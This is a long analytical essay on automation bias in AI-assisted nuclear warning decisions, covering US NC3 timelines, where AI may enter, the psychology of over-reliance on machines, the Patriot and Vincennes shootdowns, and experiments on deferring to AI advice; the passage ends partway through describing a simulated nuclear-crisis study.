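# Automation Bias and the Misreading of Adversaries in AI-Assisted Nuclear Decisions

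## How a nuclear warning reaches a decision and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its nuclear forces. All nine nuclear-armed states have some form of NC3. Artificial intelligence has begun to enter the work around these systems, mostly as decision-support software, which gives a person an assessment, forecast or recommendation to accept or reject. Several governments have promised that a human will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision could still be a poor one if an officer trusts a software output more than its reliability warrants, which psychologists call automation bias, or if the output is a poor guide to what an adversary is doing and why.

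Such errors can lead to miscalculation, a decision based on a false belief about an adversary's actions, intentions or likely response. A leader who retaliates for an attack that never happened has miscalculated, and so has one who dismisses a real attack as a test. A related danger is inadvertent escalation, in which one side takes a step it does not expect the other to see as escalatory, but the other does and responds. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* distinguishes this from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and accidental escalation, which results from mistaken or unauthorised actions.

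### From launch to order

The American system is by far the best documented, so it makes the best example. It consists of about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to an estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

Infrared satellites first detect a missile by the heat of its motor's plume, and the warning system compares the plume's signature with those of earlier launches. Solar glare, auroras and jet afterburners can also register on the sensors. Operators must therefore distinguish real events from this noise (detection), judge whether an event threatens the United States or its interests (discrimination), and pass the result to the command centres (notification). These three terms come from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) examines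 the text, released under freedom-of-information law, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The command acknowledges in the instruction that staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero. Newer rules may have replaced the instruction, though Hayes argues that the basic design still holds.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a rapid, minute-by-minute sequence for an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

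| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and the likely casualties |
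| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with codes; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |

In this sequence, the president's briefing starts at about the ninth minute, but the warning relies on satellites alone until the radars begin contributing at the tenth. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive sooner, leaving less time for every step in the table.

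Warning centres want the radar result because radar relies on different physics from infrared satellites. This procedure is called dual phenomenology, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as drawing on two independent information sources, such as infrared satellites and radar. Glare that can cause a false reading in an infrared sensor does not affect radar. Radars also make mistakes. In October 1979, one picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report, but a satellite would have found no burning motor. The second sensor is a much weaker check if a single fault can mislead both.

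According to the instruction Hayes analysed, commanders in a regional war want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. They use the same satellites as the strategic system. As a small safeguard, an operator at a regional station must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one.

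A warning passes from the sensors to the president through a series of conference calls. The fullest public account of them dates from 1980, when two US senators reported on a run of false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels: a missile display conference among duty officers, a threat assessment conference that brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference that included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events reached the second level, and no one had ever convened a missile attack conference.

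In one of the four, the ladder worked as designed. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training, and the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to the president's national security adviser, Odom (1980) recorded that the call ended after five minutes, once the officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

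### Why some states might launch before impact

Missile silos are fixed targets whose locations an enemy knows. A large first strike might destroy most of them, along with the command system and the president, so the United States built the ability to respond while an attack is still under way (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The idea dates back to at least the 1960s. A 1968 Air Force history called firing on warning the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. A critic inside the Carter administration argued that a president could decide in a few minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to (National Security Archive, 2019).

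Estimates of how long the president has to decide differ. Blair's sequence leaves up to seven minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two to three at best. Part of the gap may be definitional, since Blair's window includes listening to updates from the briefers and Lewis counts only the time for weighing options.

The Carnegie analysis names two ways for this to go wrong: the president fails to respond to a real attack, or responds to a false warning. It proposes that the president be able to order a delayed response instead. A president has never had to launch within thirty minutes, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines might survive an attack (Congressional Research Service, 2021). A false warning is less dangerous where nobody can act on it for hours, and states differ in how ready they keep their forces. SIPRI lists Russia and the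 United States as keeping forces ready to launch on warning, and France as having neither that policy nor the capability. China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI.

### Operators, analysts and leaders

Warning operators see tracks, missile counts and predicted impact areas. They have only minutes, but they can compare one data feed with another, which was enough to expose a false alarm in 1980. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Alert crews started their aircraft engines. Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were false, because satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers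 did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Hart and Goldwater traced the error to a faulty circuit in communications equipment, which had replaced zeros with twos in a routine test message. The officers could catch the error because they had direct readings from some of the sensors as well as the processed data.

Intelligence analysts have more time but a harder question to answer. They read reports and images over hours, days or weeks to try to judge what an adversary intends. They can trace a claim to its source, compare current behaviour with past behaviour, and ask for more intelligence to be collected, but they cannot measure intent the way a radar measures speed.

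Political leaders see the least raw data. According to Blair, the president gets a spoken briefing, a set of options and estimates of how many people each would kill. Senior advisers who join the call in time only listen unless the president asks for their views. A leader can question the briefers, ask whether an attack makes political sense that day, or decide to wait. But the leader cannot check a radar track, and so depends on the other two groups having done their checks.

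### Where AI can enter

Cold War early-warning systems already contained some automation, and planners used rule-based programs, which follow instructions written in advance, for missile targeting and launch logistics (Saltini, 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*). Newer systems learn patterns from data instead, which makes them more flexible and much harder to inspect. They could matter at five points in the chain from warning to decision.

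Missile tracking is the AI application closest to service. Fielded systems are semi-automated, and people interpret the results. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still describes the software's benefits as conditional on its success. It also describes a proposal to have AI look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. That could help, but in the June 1980 false alarm the sensors were working and the fault was in the communications equipment, so the tool would have had to monitor that equipment too.

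Data fusion means combining many feeds into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, requested proposals for a data-fusion system called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It wants software that merges video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports and shows the result within five seconds of the data arriving, ideally within two. Alerts must carry confidence scores, and outputs must include transparent reasoning and provenance, the record of where a claim came from. The alerts are meant to support processes ranging from those that include an analyst to those that are fully automated. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the request alongside the strain on missile-defence crews in the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Proposals were due on 24 September,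 so the request is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy but not of whether such software works.

The project description does not mention nuclear forces, but some US missile-warning radars also serve missile defence, and regional and strategic warning share satellites, so a tool bought for one job could plausibly end up feeding the other. If it does, a fused display can save an operator from monitoring six screens, but it can also remove the comparison that exposed the 1980 error unless the original feeds stay visible beside it.

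AI-generated intelligence summaries are already in use, at least in conventional war. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reports that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. There is little public evidence of similar tools inside the nuclear warning chain, but an analyst who covers a nuclear-armed adversary could use one without being part of that chain.

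Forecasts of adversary intent are much less mature. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for software that uncovers "predictive threat behaviors", which could mean anything from a satellite's next manoeuvre to an enemy's plans. According to SIPRI, software may predict outcomes governed by physical laws well, such as a missile's impact point, but fail when it has to infer thoughts from actions. Intent forecasting for nuclear warning is a proposal, and there is no public sign that such a system has been fielded.

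Recommended responses come last in the chain and carry the most risk. Saltini reports interest in AI that evaluates courses of action once sensors have detected a threat. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes software that would reorder target lists as new intelligence arrives. Both sources describe what AI might do. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he expects AI to be used throughout NC3 and to bring large benefits for early warning, but he said the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

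Saltini, Mishra and Reiner judged in July 2025 that the integration of cutting-edge AI into nuclear systems was very likely under way. They had strong evidence in a statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, that AI was central to modernising NC3. Their evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with US nuclear laboratories and agencies is weaker, because that work concerned research and model evaluation, which are only distantly related to nuclear warning. Scharre and Depp, writing a year later, say that nuclear integration is "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work continues on areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Their judgement is more recent and fits the public record better, but much of the information needed to establish how far integration has gone is secret.

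There is little public evidence about other countries. Saltini found few official documents on AI in the nuclear systems of any of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, though the United States was the most open of them. The American case also cannot represent the others, because their systems differ. Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as simpler and free of old hardware, which would make new technology quicker to install. India and Pakistan run more centralised systems with less infrastructure, which raises the risk that a single failure disables much of the system. This evidence does not show which software Chinese, Russian or Pakistani command posts use.

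### How AI outside nuclear systems still matters

AI could shape a nuclear decision even if a state kept it out of NC3, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. US early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers fire missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. Suppose that targeting software in a conventional war recommends a strike on a radar because it guides air defences, and nobody notices that the same radar watches for nuclear missiles. The attacker thinks it has opened a path for its aircraft, but the defender has lost part of its nuclear warning and has to work out why. That would be inadvertent escalation, with no AI in any nuclear system. Such a case is plausible. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine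 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use.

The other way AI can affect the decision is by shaping what people believe before the warning arrives. A president who receives a warning at the ninth minute already has views about the adversary, formed over weeks of ordinary intelligence reports. If software filtered and summarised those reports, and left out that the other side had announced an exercise, an ambiguous launch will look more like an attack, even if the satellites and radars are all working perfectly.

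## What automation bias is and what it is not

Reliance on a warning system is automation bias only when it exceeds what the system's reliability warrants. An officer who acts on a false warning has made a mistake, but has not necessarily relied on the system too much, because every warning system is sometimes wrong. Judging whether the officer was biased requires knowing how often the system is right and how often the officer would have been right without it.

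### When following a fallible machine is correct

Suppose a program and an analyst each sort radar tracks into missiles and harmless objects. The program gets 90% of them right and the analyst 80%. Over 1,000 tracks, the analyst would make 100 mistakes by always following the program and 200 by always ignoring it. Following the program is the better policy, even though the analyst will sometimes give up a correct judgement for a wrong one.

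Suppose a program is right on 90% of 1,000 tracks, an analyst is right on 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. The program is right and the analyst wrong on about 180 tracks (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2), while the analyst is right and the program wrong on about 80 (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the analyst should therefore usually defer to the program. But if the analyst can also read a sensor that is right 99% of the time, the analyst should usually not defer, by the same calculation.

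| The program (90% right) disagrees with | Tracks where the program is right | Tracks where the other source is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst who is right 80% of the time | 180 | 80 | The program |
| A sensor that is right 99% of the time | 9 | 99 | The sensor |

An analyst who sides with the program when it disagrees with the sensor will be wrong in 99 of 108 cases. The program is as accurate as it was before, but relying on it has become a bias because the analyst can see the sensor's better evidence on the next screen.

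The example treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in real decisions a false nuclear alarm and a missed attack have very different consequences. It also ignores how rare attacks are, which affects how much anyone should trust an alarm.

A system's average reliability can also be a poor guide to a particular case. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its training data included too few gig workers, but follows it anyway because it has generally been accurate. If the decision turns out wrong, they count this as bias despite the officer's low confidence, because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system about this applicant.

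Nuclear warning has a severe version of the same problem. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that rule-based software often improves reliability in predictable settings but performs poorly in novel ones. A large nuclear attack would be highly novel, and nobody has a record of how a warning system performs during one.

Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if there was evidence against the output that an operator with the right training would have had time to find and could have recognised. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it has made an error without showing automation bias.

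### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began with airline pilots in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in highly computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that come from treating automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for actively seeking and processing information. They divided these into commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong automated output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Their definition describes a mental shortcut without reference to the system's reliability, so the experimenters had to supply a benchmark by giving people a second source known to be better.

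The clearest example is an experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Eighty students flew a simple simulator, half of them with a computer aid and half without. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Participants used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, included a total of 100 events that called for a response. The aid announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so the correct choice was clear whenever the aid conflicted with them.

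| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions. People usually cite the first two rows of the table, but the last two matter just as much. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses than unaided students where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed, so they finished ahead overall. The abstract of the published paper says that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, which fits the events where the aid failed but not the totals in the NASA report. The students were right to use the aid but wrong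 to use it in place of the gauges, since they could have treated each prompt as a reason to check them.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, but afterwards they wrote in a questionnaire that the alert message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a 1992 simulator study, 75% of crews with an automated checklist wrongly shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

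### Why people rely too much

The simplest explanation is that people save effort. Checking a gauge takes attention, and people can skip it if they rely on a prompt that is usually right. Alternatively, they may look at the gauge but give it too little weight. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine a flight in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. This time the experimenters stated how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 choices. The students mostly went with the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01. The bias disappeared when the students were shown both sources, so those in the simulator had probably followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges. However, a written scenario with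 stated percentages is very different from a cockpit, and few real operators know how reliable each source is.

Two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear power station, showed a different bias, a tendency to favour whichever source recommended action. At the power station, the average was +0.36 when the computer called for an emergency shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the simulator had always recommended an action, so some of the apparent faith in the computer may have been a preference for acting. That preference does not apply directly to nuclear weapons, because shutting down the reactor was the cautious choice, unlike launching a missile.

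People may also treat the computer as an authority. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. But authority cannot fully explain why people follow automated aids. Students in the simulator thought the aid was right only about 81% of the time (the true figure was 94%), knew the gauges were perfect, and still followed the aid.

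Sharing a task with a computer can also make people feel less responsible for it. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, and according to Aviation Today the same happens when the group includes a computer. In the simulator, students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, though the students answered the questionnaire after the task and may have been explaining away their mistakes. In a follow-up with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, which suggests that a second officer at the console may not catch what the first one misses.

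Finally, people with other work to do look at the instruments less often. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that monitoring suffers when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. A heavy workload makes automation bias worse but is not necessary for it. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found the bias in single tasks, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer in scans.

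None of this shows whether people ever follow a machine after taking in the evidence against it. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and they call it weak when people never check. Their main example is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, an expert replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This improved the answer in 29 cases and worsened it in the other 38, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as automation bias.

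This conclusion is premature, because even someone who sensibly defers to a better source will lose some correct answers, as the analyst in the radar example did. The fair test is whether deferring did more harm than good overall, and a split of 38 to 29 is close enough to even that it could easily be due to chance.

A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is better evidence. Players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had formed their own view and gave it up because of the label. Since they had no information about how good the AI was, the experiment shows more clearly that they deferred to it than that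 they deferred too much.

### Why a nearly perfect system can produce more errors

Automation bias can be worse with a better system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote a finding from Lyell and Coiera's review that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has not seen the system make a mistake for a year has less reason to keep checking than one who catches a mistake every hour, and may not know what a mistake looks like.

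If operators check a system less carefully once it becomes more accurate, they can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program is wrong on 10% of its outputs and its operators, who know this, catch 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, they miss 20 errors. Engineers then cut the error rate to 3%, but the operators relax and catch only 10% of the errors, so they miss 27. If the engineers had cut the error rate to 1%, at most 10 errors could have got through even if nobody checked. A more accurate system can therefore make any given error more likely to go unnoticed while still reducing the total number missed. Whether the total rises or falls depends on how much less carefully people check.

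Checking a reliable system somewhat less is reasonable, because checking takes time. It becomes a bias when the operator does not check even though checking takes little effort and a mistake would be disastrous, as it would be in nuclear warning. An operator who does check may still miss an error, because the errors of current AI are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, as Kahn and colleagues note.

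The evidence is mixed on whether long experience makes people complacent in the same way. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Among radiologists reading mammograms, bad AI advice reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow it.

### What people confuse it with

Complacency, the concept closest to automation bias, means monitoring a system less well than one would monitor the same task by hand. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to errors made when advice is missing and automation bias to errors made when advice is incorrect, whereas Mosier and colleagues count both kinds of error as automation bias. The two concepts overlap because an operator who has stopped watching will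 miss whatever the system misses. But complacency describes how someone watches, and an operator can be complacent for years without making an error if nothing goes wrong.

Confirmation bias is the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, whatever its source. A commander who expects an attack may accept an alarm for that reason alone. One can distinguish this from automation bias by changing the source and keeping the message the same. If the commander would have believed a human scout just as readily, and would have dismissed an all-clear from the same computer, the problem is confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

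People also follow machines because their institutions make it risky not to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could predict whether an offender would reoffend but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who prescribe against the advice of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, may be flagged as overprescribers. None of these people trusts the software too much. An officer whose standing orders require action on a high-confidence alert is in the same position, and persuading that officer to be more sceptical would not change the response.

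It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision reflects automation bias. One example is Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. According to early reports, analysts approved its suggestions within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable time to check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports were probably wrong and that the outcome reflected the confidence level that commanders had chosen to accept. Both groups hold the people who set the rules responsible, though they disagree about the facts.

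Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which a person rejects an automated output that is reliable enough to follow. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier distinguished the misuse of automation (over-reliance) from its disuse. Later experiments found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than they do. In the radar example, an analyst who overrules the program whenever they disagree saves 80 tracks and loses 180.

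The same benchmark therefore identifies both errors, but Kahn and colleagues point out that someone with well-calibrated trust makes neither. They also suggest that aversion gets less attention because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

### Two shootdowns

During the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, who draw on a 2004 paper by Cummings, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. If this account is complete, the operators showed strong automation bias.

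The Tornado inquiry complicates this reading. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile, that the aircraft had not returned a friendly reply to an electronic query, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Knowing that the system was sometimes wrong would not have shown the crew that it was wrong about this track, and their main cross-check seemed to support the classification. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later reported that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The reliance was excessive, since the system could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, but much of the excess came from the army's training and procedures, so automation bias describes the organisation better than the crew in this case.

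In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harmful algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement. If they had relied on the system's data, they probably would not have fired.

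But people can reject an output only if they know what it is. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing along a commercial route, while crew members reported that it was descending. Investigators concluded that a brief military transponder signal, probably from another aircraft, had helped to convince some of the crew that they faced an Iranian F-14 fighter, and that they had then unconsciously made later information fit that belief, which is much closer to confirmation bias. Algorithm aversion describes the result, in which human judgement displaced accurate data, but it explains the cause poorly, because the crew believed that Aegis's readings supported them and had not decided that the system was unreliable.

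## Experiments on how far people follow AI advice in military and nuclear tasks

Unlike an inquiry into a shootdown, an experiment can compare what people do with a computer's advice, without it, and with the same wrong answer from a human officer, because the researcher chooses the advice and knows whether it is right. Few experiments on automation bias have used military tasks. The two most informative both asked people to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The only one that simulated a nuclear crisis is an undergraduate thesis.

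### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a simple military task in 2022 to about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did five easier test rounds and five harder ones, with only 10 or 7 seconds for each and some of the features partly or completely hidden.

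After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. The wording was otherwise identical, so participants who put special trust in machines should follow the AI's advice more often than the analyst's.

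Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. Labeling the adviser as an AI did not consistently make them more likely to switch. They switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is still learning. In rounds with AI advice, the claim of extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points.

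Their main finding concerns what people already knew about AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant would switch after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (how much they had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
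| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot can tell when to check its advice.

However, the curve measures how often people changed their answers. Half of the advice was correct, so switching could mean replacing a wrong answer with a right one, which is a good use of the AI. Another result is better evidence that knowledge helps people judge when to follow the AI. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one, rather than the reverse, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

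A more serious problem is that most participants were bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to defer to a thoroughly tested algorithm, even in rounds where it is wrong. Participants seem to have grasped this to some extent, since those who got every practice round right switched answers in only 18% of AI-advised rounds, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who defers to AI than about who defers too much.

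The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model allowed for only one bend, so it could not have fit a more complicated shape, although the raw averages also rise and then fall. The study gives reasonable evidence that a little exposure to AI can make people more willing to follow it, but weaker evidence that expertise protects them.

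### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who are training to become army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

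Either result seemed plausible beforehand. Officers preparing for fast-moving battles might rely on software to keep up, while cadets who study AI and military decision-making might be quicker to doubt it.

To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues counted only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, and only those with AI advice. They recorded a commission error when someone switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended, and algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the person did not switch to its answer.

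| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Commission errors | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Correct advice rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted commission-error rate, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for the adjusted rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the AI was right and nobody could make a commission error. The adjusted estimates use only the 870 rounds with wrong advice across the two groups, so the rates roughly double. The adjustment also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this changes little. If exactly half the AI's advice was wrong, the unadjusted rates in rounds with wrong advice would be 7.8% and 18.0%.

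Even the adjusted rates do not measure how often people gave up a correct answer, because anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no correct answer to give up. Cadets averaged 77% correct in practice and civilians 52%. If both groups did as well in the test rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35%.

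The figures for rejecting correct advice, 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or almost nine in ten, may overstate how often cadets overruled the AI. The totals are about what one would expect if they include every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received matching advice from the AI would keep the same answer, and this would apparently count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

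The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion. The practice scores suggest that the second conclusion is wrong. If people were as accurate in the test as in practice, the AI had a mistake to correct in only about 60 of the cadets' rounds and 380 of the civilians'. Cadets would then have accepted the correction about half the time and civilians about a fifth of the time. These are rough estimates, and the true shares could be quite different. Still, they suggest that, despite the nearly identical 44.4% and 45.1%, the cadets were better at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

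Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that West Point's training caused any of this. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, by which time people had much more experience with AI tools. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft before AI was involved.

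AI knowledge does not obviously explain the gap either. Cadets had far more of it, and 33 of the 236 answered both quiz questions correctly. But once the statistical model controlled for group, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would make a commission error. The model tested only for a linear effect, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the larger survey.

The cadets did consider how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while civilians switched about equally often in both cases. (The paper's summary statistics put overall switching about twice as high, so the difference between the conditions is more reliable than the percentages themselves.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated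 trust. Trusting a tested adviser more was sensible, but the cadets were responding to an assurance of testing that did not reflect accuracy, because the experimenters had assigned right and wrong advice at random. An officer in a warning centre would likewise have to take the word of whoever had tested the software.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

The undergraduate thesis, an online manuscript that has not been peer-reviewed, put people in a position much closer to that of a leader facing a false warning. The 113 participants worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. In each crisis, they estimated the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and chose whether to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea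 had launched.

One group worked from the indicators alone. Two others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though the researcher controlled its content. One of these two groups saw sensible assessments in the first four crises. The other saw the AI fail once, when it rated a low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

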